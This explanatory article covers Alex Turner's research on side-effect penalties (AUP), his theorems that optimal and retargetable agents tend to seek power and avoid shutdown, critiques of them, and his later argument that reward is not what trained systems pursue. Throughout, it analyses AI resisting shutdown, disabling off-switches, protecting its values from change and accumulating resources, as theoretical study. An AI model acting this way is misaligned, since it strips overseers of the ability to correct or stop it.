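# Alex Turner's power-seeking theorems, his reassessment of them, and the origins of shard theory

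## How the problem of side effects led Turner to study power

Alex Turner works on AI alignment, the problem of getting capable AI systems to act as people intend. Between 2019 and 2022, as a doctoral student at Oregon State University, Turner developed a method for limiting the side effects of an AI agent's actions and proved theorems showing that, in many environments, gaining power is the best way to serve most goals. The theorems gave mathematical support to a long-standing argument for worrying about advanced AI. From 2022, Turner held that their framing relied on a mistaken view of what reward does in training. Turner took up shard theory, in which training produces many influences on a system's decisions, each triggered by particular contexts, rather than a single goal of maximizing reward.

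Turner studied side effects before power. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, the dissertation that collects the doctoral papers, Turner (2022) describes setting out to understand how agents damage the world around them and developing a theory of power along the way.

### Reward, policy and instrumental convergence

Suppose a robot carries boxes across a factory to a loading bay. A Markov decision process (MDP) models this task as a set of states (where the robot and boxes are, which machines still work), a set of actions (move, lift, wait) and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, such as 1 for a box in the bay and 0 for anything else. A policy is a rule for what the robot does in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible. In reinforcement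 learning, a program improves its policy by trial and error, using the rewards it receives.

The value of "the most reward possible" depends on the discount rate, a number γ between 0 and 1. Reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. At γ = 0.996, the default in Turner's first experiments, a box that reaches the bay in a hundred steps counts about two thirds as much as one that reaches it now, while at γ = 0.9 it counts for almost nothing.

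This reward function leaves out the machines, so if the shortest way to the bay goes through a fragile one, the optimal policy sends the robot through it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, treat the writing of reward functions as a game over many rounds, in which the designers supply a reward function, watch what the agent does, and correct their mistake. If the robot goes to the wrong place, the designers lose one round, but if it wrecks expensive equipment, they lose every later round too, because correcting the reward function doesn't bring the equipment back.

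If the factory has an off-switch that the robot can block with little effort, the optimal policy blocks it, because a robot that is off delivers no boxes. The same holds if the reward is for sweeping floors or painting vases. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, Omohundro (2009) argued that a chess-playing robot would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, since it plays no chess while off, and would acquire space, energy and matter because these help with almost all goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the thesis and stated it more carefully, arguing that some means raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Even an agent that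 places no value on its own survival has a reason to survive if its goal extends into the future and its presence then would help achieve it.

Omohundro and Bostrom made their arguments in words, and neither defined a set of goals on which anyone could check the "almost all". Turner later tried to do so, after coming to the problem through side effects.

### Attainable utility preservation

Nobody could list every bad side effect and attach a penalty to each, so Turner's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), doesn't require such a list. The attainable utility of a goal is the most value an agent could get for that goal from its current situation. Wrecking a machine lowers the attainable utility of every goal that involves the machine, probably including the goal the designers should have written down. So AUP penalizes the agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals,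 in the hope that this protects its ability to achieve the right one.

The designers begin by picking the other goals, called auxiliary reward functions. In the first experiments these were random: each state got a random number between 0 and 1, with no thought for crates, vases or people. For each auxiliary goal i the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the attainable utility of that goal once it has taken action a in state s. It then compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅, and adds up the differences:

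PENALTY(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

The raw total depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiply all the auxiliary rewards by ten and the goals stay the same, yet the penalty grows tenfold. A scaling term cancels this:

SCALE(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅)

The agent then trains on the task reward R minus the scaled penalty, with a coefficient λ to set how much the penalty matters:

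R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals. If the robot waits, it can still get 10 for one and 6 for the other. Driving through the machine reduces these to 4 and 5. The penalty is 6 + 1 = 7. Dividing by the scale, 10 + 6 = 16, and multiplying by λ = 0.67 gives a loss of about 0.29 reward. A step along a detour might leave 9.9 and 6, for a loss of about 0.004. The box is worth 1 either way, so the robot gets more total reward by taking a short detour, even though no one programmed it to avoid the machine.

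Turner and colleagues suggest loosely interpreting λ as how much the designer distrusts the task reward. In their test environments, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scale, and finishing the task gives a net reward of 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes. A cautious designer can therefore start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful.

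AUP uses a stepwise baseline, which compares acting with doing nothing from the current state at each step. Comparing the present with the starting state would penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing the present with the world as it would have been had the agent never acted creates a different problem. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt could collect its reward, then put the vase back on the belt to avoid a penalty, because the vase would have broken without its intervention.

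The stepwise baseline has its own flaw. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan asked Turner about an example from work by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues. An agent opens a door to leave a house, and wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, inaction leads to a broken vase, so closing the door counts as a change and is penalized. Turner had no clean fix. The baseline should leave room for people to react to what the agent did, but it treats the wind the same way.

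### Why gains in ability count against the agent

The penalty uses an absolute value, so it applies when an agent becomes better able to do things as well as when it becomes less able. This looks like a mistake at first, because designers have no obvious reason to object to a more capable robot. Krakovna's earlier method, relative reachability, penalizes an agent only for making states harder to reach.

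The absolute value bars are meant to produce an agent that accepts shutdown without seeking it. Suppose the robot predicts that the engineers will switch it off if it waits. Once off, it can achieve essentially nothing for any auxiliary goal, so hiding somewhere in the factory raises its attainable utility for nearly all of them compared with waiting. A penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding, but a penalty on change in either direction penalizes it heavily. It also penalizes the robot for switching itself off when nobody asked, since that is a large loss.

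This design choice is the part of AUP that matters most for what came later. Penalizing only losses would discourage an agent from breaking things. Penalizing gains as well also discourages it from making itself more able to achieve goals in general, which is close to what Turner would soon define as power.

### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, small grids where an agent moves up, down, left or right, or waits, for at most 20 steps. In Options, the direct route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner permanently. In Damage, the direct route runs into a pacing human. In Correction, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch. Offset uses the vase on the conveyor belt. In Interference, a pallet is already on its way to a human, and the agent should leave the pallet alone. The agent scored 1 for completing the task and −2 for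 causing the side effect, but it never observed the −2. By default, AUP used 30 random auxiliary goals, with γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67.

The model-free version of AUP learns from experience alone, and the authors averaged its performance over 50 trials. The full version also plans nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment. An ablation, in which the authors changed one design choice at a time, gave these results, where a pass means the best available outcome:

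| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, with planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, model-free | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
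| Ordinary Q-learning, no penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Model-free AUP fails on Correction because its penalty for disabling the off-switch is too small. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. At γ = 0.996, the goal's attainable utility is 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits, because the calculation assumes that after waiting the agent will do what is best for the goal, which is to disable the switch one step later. The penalty is therefore 1, although the true difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250. The planning version avoids this problem by comparing what happens if the agent acts and then does nothing for several steps with what happens if it does nothing throughout, so it compares an agent that is still running with one that has been shut off.

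That fix works well with a perfect model of the world. Without one, AUP failed the test most relevant to human control, which was whether the agent would leave its off-switch alone. The model-free agent did so only when λ exceeded 1, the range in which it also does not finish ordinary tasks.

The table also does not show that preserving attainable utility is better than preserving reachability. Turner and his co-authors expected relative reachability to pass all five tests once it had the stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains. AUP needed less computation, since relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states. More surprisingly, AUP worked with very few auxiliary goals, even random ones, and five were enough in the Options test.

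### SafeLife

A gridworld has dozens of states. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built SafeLife, a much larger test suite based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), they described AUP as promising but said it needed further research before it could be applied to large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied AUP to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns of cells, and disturbing green cells along the way does not affect its reward. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end of an episode differ from how they would have been if the agent had not interfered.

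Assigning random rewards to billions of states would produce goals too hard to learn, so Turner and his coauthors generated one auxiliary goal differently. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while an autoencoder, a type of neural network, learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then learned to estimate its attainable utility for a million steps and trained on the task with the penalty for another 3.9 million, as λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. This version dropped the scaling term.

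The baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the task reward and no penalty. On append-still-easy, AUP caused 27.8% as many side effects as PPO and overtook it on reward. On append-spawn, where new cells keep appearing at random, AUP caused 39% as many side effects and earned 111% of PPO's reward. It did less well on the other two tasks. On prune-still-easy, it caused about three quarters as many side effects as PPO and earned about the same reward. On append-still, it caused 63% as many and earned less reward.

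A cruder method, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its initial state, beat AUP on side effects in both of those weaker cases, though it earned less reward. Leaving everything as it was is a decent rule when little changes on its own, but on append-spawn the agent following it usually earned nothing. AUP's advantages are therefore that it works better in environments that change on their own and that it lets an agent move things that it can move back.

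The main comparisons in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used the same environments for training and evaluation. In a separate sweep on append-still-easy that included fresh environments every episode, even AUP's worst settings had lower side-effect scores than PPO. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, published its referees' reports on the draft. One referee complained that several of the main results overlapped heavily and that the practical meaning of a lower score was unclear. Another doubted that realistic settings would offer a clear "do nothing" action. The second referee's objection seems more serious, since every version of the penalty needs such an action.

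Later researchers have kept the penalty but changed what goes into it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary attainable utilities with scores from any set of overseers and adjusts λ as the agent runs, to hold the long-run rate of bad outcomes to a chosen target. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings and ranks it fourth of five objectives, just above the task itself.

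### The question AUP left open

Turner came to doubt that AUP could restrain very capable systems. If developers could set how much impact an AI may have, Turner told AXRP, competition would push them to set the limit too high. Even so, the experiments had left a puzzle. If goals were unrelated to one another, a designer would have to draw an enormous number at random before finding one that protected the crate. Yet five random goals were enough in a gridworld and one was enough in SafeLife, where, surprisingly, four or eight did worse than one. Turner and colleagues suspected that attainable utilities rise and fall together across goals, so an action that greatly reduces an agent's ability to achieve many goals will usually affect its ability to achieve any given one.

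Turner wanted to know what about the structure of the world makes preserving an agent's ability to pursue random goals protect the things people care about. In simple cases, the same change affects the agent's ability to pursue different goals in the same way. A dead agent can pursue neither of two goals, and a faster one can probably pursue both better. These examples don't show when the pattern holds or how strong it is, and Turner admitted on AXRP to having had "no idea" of the formal answer in 2019. While working through small MDPs by hand to find that answer, Turner noticed that the puzzle was instrumental convergence in another form. If being switched off is bad for nearly every goal, then staying on is useful for nearly every goal. "This is actually why I wrote the second paper", Turner said of the work that defines power and proves the theorems about it.

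## The case that most goals favour seeking power

AUP scores an action by how far it changes the attainable utility of a few random goals. Averaging attainable utility over a wide range of goals measures how much an agent can achieve from its current state. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls a version of this average POWER and proves that, in many environments, seeking power is optimal for most reward functions. NeurIPS published the paper in 2021, and a sequel followed in 2022.

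### POWER as an average over goals

Philosophers have defined power in many ways. Turner and colleagues chose a definition on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(s, γ) be the attainable utility of a reward function R from state s. To get POWER, choose a distribution of reward functions and average:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1, since a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit. After both corrections, POWER is on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

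Their small worked example is easier to follow as a building in which each room is a state. Each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The cellar door locks behind the agent, so the agent collects the cellar's reward forever. That reward is 1/2 on average, so the cellar has POWER 1/2.

The east wing has a hall and a balcony, and the agent can stay in either indefinitely. From the hall, the best policy is to settle wherever the reward is higher. The larger of two rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the east hall has POWER 2/3.

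The west wing also has a hall and a balcony, but the agent must return to the hall after each step on the balcony. Let x be the hall's reward and y the balcony's. Staying in the hall gives x per step, and alternating gives a discounted average of (y + γx)/(1 + γ). The better of the two equals (max(x, y) + γx)/(1 + γ), so the west hall has POWER (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.5 this is about 0.61, between the cellar and the east hall. As γ approaches 1 it falls to about 0.58, because the agent can spend only half its steps on the balcony even when the reward there is higher.

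An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. But POWER depends on the chosen distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution gives reward only in the cellar, the cellar has the highest POWER. A claim about "most goals" therefore needs a way of counting goals that doesn't depend on first picking a convenient distribution.

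### Shuffling rewards

Suppose the agent stands at an entrance and can enter either wing, but can't return. In the west wing, it can stay in the hall or alternate between the hall and the balcony. In the east wing, it can do either of these or stay on the balcony. The east wing therefore contains a copy of the west wing's options.

If a reward function makes west strictly better, swapping the rewards of the two wings, hall for hall and balcony for balcony, makes east strictly better. The agent can now earn in the east whatever it could earn in the west before, by doing the same things there, and the west now offers no more than the east did before. Repeating the swap restores the original rewards, so two different reward functions never turn into the same one. Each reward function that makes west better therefore has its own partner that makes east better.

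The pairing doesn't work in the other direction. Suppose the east balcony has a reward of 1, the west balcony 0.9 and everything else 0, and γ is close to 1. Going east is better because it earns 1 per step. It is still better after the exchange, because the east balcony gives 0.9 at every step, while the agent can collect the west balcony's reward of 1 only every other step, for an average of 0.5.

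The orbit of a reward function is the set of all versions made by shuffling which states get which rewards. Turner and colleagues define "most" within each orbit: for every reward function, at least as many members of its orbit make east strictly better than west as the reverse. They compare this to a vote that the branch with more options never loses. If that branch also has an option, such as the east balcony, that is uniquely best for some goal and has no counterpart in the copy, it wins the vote outright in some orbits.

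This result is strong in one respect, because it holds for every reward function and needs no assumption about how likely each one is. The same exchange works on distributions of reward functions, so the east hall also has at least as much POWER as the west hall under most shufflings of any bounded distribution. When the rewards are independent draws from a single distribution, shuffling leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so its orbit has one member. The east hall is then at least as likely as the west hall to be optimal.

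In another respect the result is weak, because a tie counts as "most" and every member of an orbit counts equally. Turner and colleagues noted in the paper that people may be more likely to specify some members than others, and critics later pressed this point.

### Why most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown

Few environments contain branches that match as neatly as the two wings. Turner and colleagues covered more cases by considering agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future (γ = 1). Rewards along the way then don't matter, only how often the agent visits each state in the long run. Two parts of an environment can therefore have different corridors and still offer matching places to end up. Many standard test environments have this regularity. For example, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its possible long-run behaviours divide into three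 matching sets, one for each room.

Under the theorem, most reward functions make it optimal for these agents to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run outcomes, provided that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller and that neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes. Shutdown is the simplest application. An agent that is off stays off, so shutdown is a single long-run outcome. If a reward function makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping shutdown's reward with that of any other state in which the agent could remain forever makes staying on optimal.

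By the same argument, most reward functions make it suboptimal for a robot to idle forever on any one spot. But the robot can cross that spot on its way elsewhere, whereas it can't go anywhere once it is shut down, so agents of this kind tend to avoid shutdown altogether.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, the arcade game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and flees ghosts. They keep the game's rules but drop its score, so that a reward function can assign any number to any state. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him and the game stays in a "game over" state. If he goes right, he can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to go left, even though most of them don't resemble the real score.

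The proof guarantees only that at least as many goals favour survival as don't. With one outcome on the left and thousands on the right, a bare majority seems far too low, and Turner and colleagues asked whether having many possible exchanges, rather than one, would guarantee a larger majority.

### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

The sequel answers that question and also drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, considered any procedure whose choices depend on a parameter that someone can change, such as a utility function. The version in Turner's dissertation explains the idea with playing cards. Box A holds a diamond, box B holds a heart and a spade, and the agent may take one card. Suppose that one card is worth 10, another 5 and the third nothing. There are six ways to assign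 these values, and an agent that takes the most valuable card chooses as follows:

| Diamond (box A) | Heart (box B) | Spade (box B) | Box chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | A |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | A |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | B |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | B |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | B |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | B |

An agent that takes the most valuable card chooses box B under four of the six utility functions. An agent that takes the least valuable card also chooses box B in four cases, though not the same four. An agent that ignores the values and picks a card at random chooses box B two thirds of the time. A satisficer, which picks at random among the cards worth at least 3, always chooses box B in two cases and is equally likely to choose either box in the other four. The tendency to choose box B therefore doesn't depend on the agent being good at getting what it values.

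These procedures are all retargetable. A procedure is retargetable from A to B if some shuffle of its parameter turns every setting that makes A more likely to be chosen than B into one that makes B more likely to be chosen than A. An agent that takes the diamond regardless of the values is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli's main theorem is that if a procedure has n such shuffles, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. The proof counts the settings. Each one that favours A yields n that favour B, one per shuffle, and no setting appears twice. In the card example n is 2, because the diamond can trade values with the heart or with the spade, and the table shows the split of four to two. If gaining power opened up a thousand separate copies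 of what the agent could do without it, at most one setting in 1,001 would favour going without it.

They also proved that any procedure that chooses between outcomes solely by their expected utility is retargetable in this way, as long as the larger set contains copies of the smaller. By these theorems, telling an AI to settle for a good enough result instead of the best one possible doesn't avoid power-seeking, because the number of outcomes that require power matters more than how hard the agent optimizes.

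### Montezuma's Revenge and better training

Developers train AI systems rather than giving them a utility function and a list of outcomes, so Turner and Tadepalli also asked whether training is retargetable. Their example was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is hard for reinforcement learning because rewards are rare.

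The argument begins with an agent that perfectly maximizes a reward based on what the screen shows after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the agent leaves the first room than if it stays, so the reward assignments that favour leaving outnumber those that favour staying by roughly the ratio of the two numbers of screens. Designers wouldn't assign a separate reward to every possible screen, however. They would be more likely to reward the items the agent is carrying, with one weight for each of the four kinds. Turner's dissertation shows that when these weights are shuffled among the kinds of item, the shuffles that favour leaving still outnumber those that favour staying by at least three to one.

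A trained agent can do only what its training lets it discover. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room under rewards of this kind, so reordering the reward weights could not send it elsewhere. Suppose a better algorithm can explore the next three rooms, one of which contains a sword. If it produces an agent that stays behind with the key, the key must have a higher weight than the sword, and swapping the two weights would make the agent go for the sword. Go-Explore, an algorithm that had recently solved the game, can probably find most of what the level contains, and Turner and Tadepalli judged it even more retargetable.

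Turner and Tadepalli expected the pattern to hold generally, because developers can direct a useful training method at many different tasks, and retargetability measures that flexibility. On this view, the reinforcement learning agents of 2022 were safe because they could not learn anything as complicated as thwarting their designers, and better training would remove that protection. The argument is based on the game's layout and the algorithms' known behaviour, without new training runs, and Turner and Tadepalli label the step from games to advanced AI as speculation. It also assumes a link between the reward function used in training and what the trained agent goes on to pursue. A footnote in the published paper qualifies that link, which Turner had by then begun to reject.

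Power-seeking tendencies come from retargetability over final outcomes, rather than over single actions. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the agent has five possible actions. A procedure retargetable only over its next action would choose something other than "down" for most of its settings, by four to one, even if "down" were the only way to survive. Turner and Tadepalli thought that this kind of retargetability was less worrying, and less useful to developers.

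### Limits that the papers state

The first paper covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Most real tasks are only partly observable, and learned policies are rarely optimal. The sequel relaxes optimality, and its main theorem doesn't require a finite environment. But Turner and Tadepalli did not see how to apply it to partly observable environments with infinitely many states. Random events can also break the exact match between sets of options that the proofs need. The shutdown result applies only at γ = 1. Turner and colleagues showed that an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close to 1, but they left the corresponding result about which actions are optimal to future work.

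Optimal policies do not seek POWER by definition. In one small environment with uniform random rewards, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to a state with POWER 2/3. Yet north-east is optimal with probability 2/3 and north with probability 1/3. The northern state gives access to every long-run outcome that matters in the north-east, and others, but going there is a detour for most goals. POWER is an average over goals, so a large gain for a minority of them can raise it. POWER and the probability of being optimal agree at a fork whose branches lead to separate sets of outcomes, if one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues thought such forks were reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

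POWER can also overstate what a real agent is able to do, because it counts policies the agent doesn't know how to carry out, such as choosing the winning lottery ticket. An appendix therefore defines a variant that excludes such policies. On that measure, an agent gains power by learning as well as by moving to a better position.

Avoiding shutdown is also much less than taking over the world's resources, and Turner's argument for the larger claim is informal. He compares the final states an agent could reach with $1,000 and two months to those it could reach with $1,000,000 and two years. The second set should be much larger, and extending the comparison suggests that optimal policies tend to seek nearly all available resources. Turner calls this speculation. The theorems concern an agent alone in its environment. Much of the argument for catastrophe depends on agents that seek POWER taking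 it from others, and Turner and colleagues wrote that they didn't yet understand formally if, when or why that happens.

They also acknowledged that designers try to write good reward functions rather than choosing them blindly. But they argued that it may still be hard to find the members of an orbit that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

### A partial answer about AUP

The dissertation partly explains why AUP works even with random goals. The AUP penalty counts gains and losses in attainable utility alike, whereas in the change in POWER, leaving aside the rescaling, gains offset losses. An average of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the average. So when the auxiliary goals come from the same distribution that defines POWER, the average penalty is at least as large as the change in POWER, whether POWER rises or falls.

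Suppose an action raises attainable utility by 3 for one goal and by 5 for another. The average change and the average penalty are both 4. If the action instead raises the first by 3 and lowers the second by 3, POWER stays the same, but the average penalty is 3. An agent under AUP therefore can't gain much POWER without a large penalty, though it may also be penalised for changes that don't affect its POWER. This explains why the planning version of AUP accepted shutdown in the Correction gridworld.

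Turner also showed why the penalty doesn't stop the agent from acting. If auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can step back and forth between two states, the average unscaled penalty for moving between them is less than 1. The penalty for an irreversible change could be as high as 1/(1 − γ), which was 250 in the first experiments. How many auxiliary goals AUP needs, and why a single one had worked best in SafeLife, remained unexplained.

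### The conclusions of May 2022

In the dissertation, completed in May 2022, Turner drew a stronger conclusion than either paper had proved. Since most possible goals conflict with human ones, Turner wrote in the abstract, "the agent would very probably resist correction." In the introduction, Turner applies this to the common suggestion that people could simply switch off a misbehaving AI. Most objectives score higher under plans that avoid shutdown, and an AI smarter than any human would have prepared for the off-switch. The theorems support this conclusion only if "most" of an orbit can be treated as a probability and a trained agent pursues its objective in roughly the way an optimal policy pursues reward.

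Turner also expected that alignment would need many years of research and that laboratories would have strong incentives to deploy impressive systems before that research was finished. He estimated a roughly 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the field changed course. The theorems don't yield that number, and the dissertation doesn't set out the full case for it but refers readers to books by Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

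## Turner's later view: reward is not what a trained system pursues

While Turner was working on the theorems, other researchers questioned whether conclusions about optimal policies could be applied to trained agents. He defended this inference at first, later doubted it, and from 2022 publicly rejected it.

### Early objections

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued this point further in an online discussion with Turner. Ngo agreed that a highly intelligent agent that could already plan, but had no goals yet, would probably come to seek power if trained on a random reward function. But he argued that training usually starts from a randomly initialised neural network, which would probably get stuck in mediocre behaviour and never learn to form goals. Ngo concluded that "thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided". The optimal policy for a human would probably include vast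 knowledge from birth, which doesn't help anyone predict what people do.

Turner answered that a physicist who models a cow as a sphere, and then asks which differences from real cows matter, is better off than one who refuses to model cows. Ngo replied that Turner had in effect made the cow infinitely heavy, so Turner seemed to be predicting that it would roll downhill but was really predicting that it would swallow the hill. Finding the optimal policy in anything like the real world would take infinite computation, so Ngo thought such a policy was closer to a cheat sheet than to great skill.

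Turner's better argument was that an agent doesn't have to be optimal to notice what people can notice. If people can see that shutdown is bad for most goals, a superintelligent agent can see it too. Similarly, anyone can predict that Garry Kasparov won't allow checkmate in two moves, even though nobody can predict how he will open the game.

This answers the complaint about optimality fairly well, and the sequel later proved its results without assuming optimality. It doesn't answer Ngo's other complaint, that the goals agents learn may differ greatly from the reward functions people can write down. If training were much better at producing agents that follow rules than agents that plan towards outcomes, almost every reward function would yield an agent with no particular interest in power. Turner granted that this mattered but thought the theorems still helped. He later added a note to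 the exchange saying that ignoring Ngo "was a serious error and made my work way less impactful".

In 2021 another commenter, who had probably spent more than 40 hours on the first paper and its drafts, warned people not to cite it as formal proof of a core alignment argument. They complained that the paper gave no simple description of the environments its theorems cover, and that small changes could take an environment outside them. The proof requires swapping the "game over" state with another state where the agent could be guaranteed to end up. This swap fails in Pac-Man if one ghost moves at random and the ghosts' positions are part of the state, because no policy that keeps Pac-Man alive for now is guaranteed to reach any particular final state. Turner disputed most of the criticism. He agreed that the paper didn't prove a core alignment argument but thought he had hedged it enough.

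By September 2021 Turner had his own doubts about objective maximization. In the AXRP interview he called it "an unnatural or improper frame" for getting good behaviour from advanced AI. A maximizer ranks all the outcomes it could bring about and picks the top one, and Turner thought that very few objectives would put a safe outcome at the top. He also thought that people don't work this way, except in the trivial sense that any behaviour maximizes an objective that gives 1 to what actually happened and 0 to everything else. At this stage he used the theorems as a reason not to build maximizers. Within a year he was arguing that reinforcement learning probably wouldn't produce reward maximizers.

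### What reward does in training

Turner made that argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay that grew out of conversations with the researcher Quintin Pope. He predicted that trained agents will probably not care mainly about reward. He also described a reward function as a schedule of reinforcement, whereas he had previously treated it as a ranking of outcomes.

The essay applies most directly to policy-gradient methods, a family of algorithms that includes PPO, the baseline in the SafeLife experiments. A neural network with weights θ gives each action a in situation s a probability π(a | s). The agent acts and receives a reward R. In REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind, the algorithm then adjusts the weights:

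change in θ = α · (R − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely in that situation. The step size α is fixed, and b is a baseline, such as the usual reward. Reward therefore sets how far the weights move, and a reward below the baseline moves them in the opposite direction.

For example, a cleaning robot's whole policy could be a single weight w. When the robot sees trash, it picks it up with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is 50% at w = 0. With a learning rate of α = 1 and a baseline of b = 0, picking up the trash and getting a reward of 1 raises w to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. A reward of 2 would have raised w to 1 and the probability to 73%. The update makes the robot more likely to pick up trash, but nothing in the robot represents the reward or a desire for more of it.

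A large network could still learn to pursue reward. Turner counts an agent as a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. His main example of how reward affects learning is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite: that the shop is nearby, that it will be fun to see friends. Thoughts about reward itself get stronger only if the person was having them. Someone who went in thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" would become a little more of a reward seeker.

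Suppose a person trains the cleaning robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in the bin, and the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. It could press the button itself. But training has made it care about cleaning up trash, and it can predict that pressing the button would turn it into an agent that presses buttons and leaves trash on the floor. That result is bad by its current standards, so it doesn't press the button.

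This step relies on instrumental convergence because it assumes that agents with many different goals will protect those goals from change. Pope pointed out in a footnote that the robot might therefore want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its values against its wishes. So the essay gives a reason to worry less about agents seizing their own reward signal, but it doesn't rule out agents seeking power for other ends.

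Turner also addressed proofs that some algorithms converge on an optimal policy. Value iteration, for example, estimates the value of every state and repeatedly passes value back to the states that lead there. If a drug on the far side of the world is rewarding enough, its value eventually reaches the agent's current state, and the agent sets off to take it. Turner replied that such proofs don't apply to real agents, because an agent that tried every action would soon kill itself, and training can't reinforce drug-taking in an agent that never takes drugs.

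Another argument for reward-seeking is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answered that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for agents that seek reward, the goal or red things. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet most people don't pursue it. This shows that selection alone doesn't determine what an agent pursues, but not that reward-seeking is unlikely, and the essay has no experiments that would show that.

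Turner acknowledged that some people care about reward for its own sake, and he expected intelligent agents to have weaker, secondary values of that kind. He thought that training on very varied tasks might make agents care more about reward, since reward is what the tasks have in common. He had not worked out what happens when training starts from a language model. In November 2022 he corrected the essay's claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, which is not true of policy-gradient methods in general. The corrected version says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations and thereby shapes the network's thinking.

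On Turner's later view, the power-seeking theorems count reward functions, which are not the same as trained agents' goals. If those goals are whatever training happened to build, the theorems' result about shutdown doesn't show what most trained agents will want. Turner wrote about the idea that agents pursue reward, "I did my PhD on RL theory, and I still believed it".

### Systems that plan

The strongest objection is that some systems don't rely only on reinforced habits. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, combines a network that evaluates positions with a search through possible future moves. In 2024 a commenter argued that this search does maximize reward, and that the network only stores shortcuts for it. Given enough time, the search reaches the ends of games, where the reward is known, and corrects the network's mistakes along the way. The program will sacrifice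 a piece the network has learned to rate highly if the search shows that doing so wins.

Turner replied that AlphaZero's search mostly consults the network's learned evaluations, so the whole system might be pursuing something that correlated with reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces. He said he would agree with the objection if the system chose its moves mainly by searching on the reward signal itself. This is hard to test in chess, because winning and reward coincide there. But the objection seems right for any system that checks its plans against the reward function as it runs. Turner had first thought that the essay's main lessons also held for systems that plan with a model of the world, but in September 2023 he added a note that it addresses policy-gradient methods without such a model.

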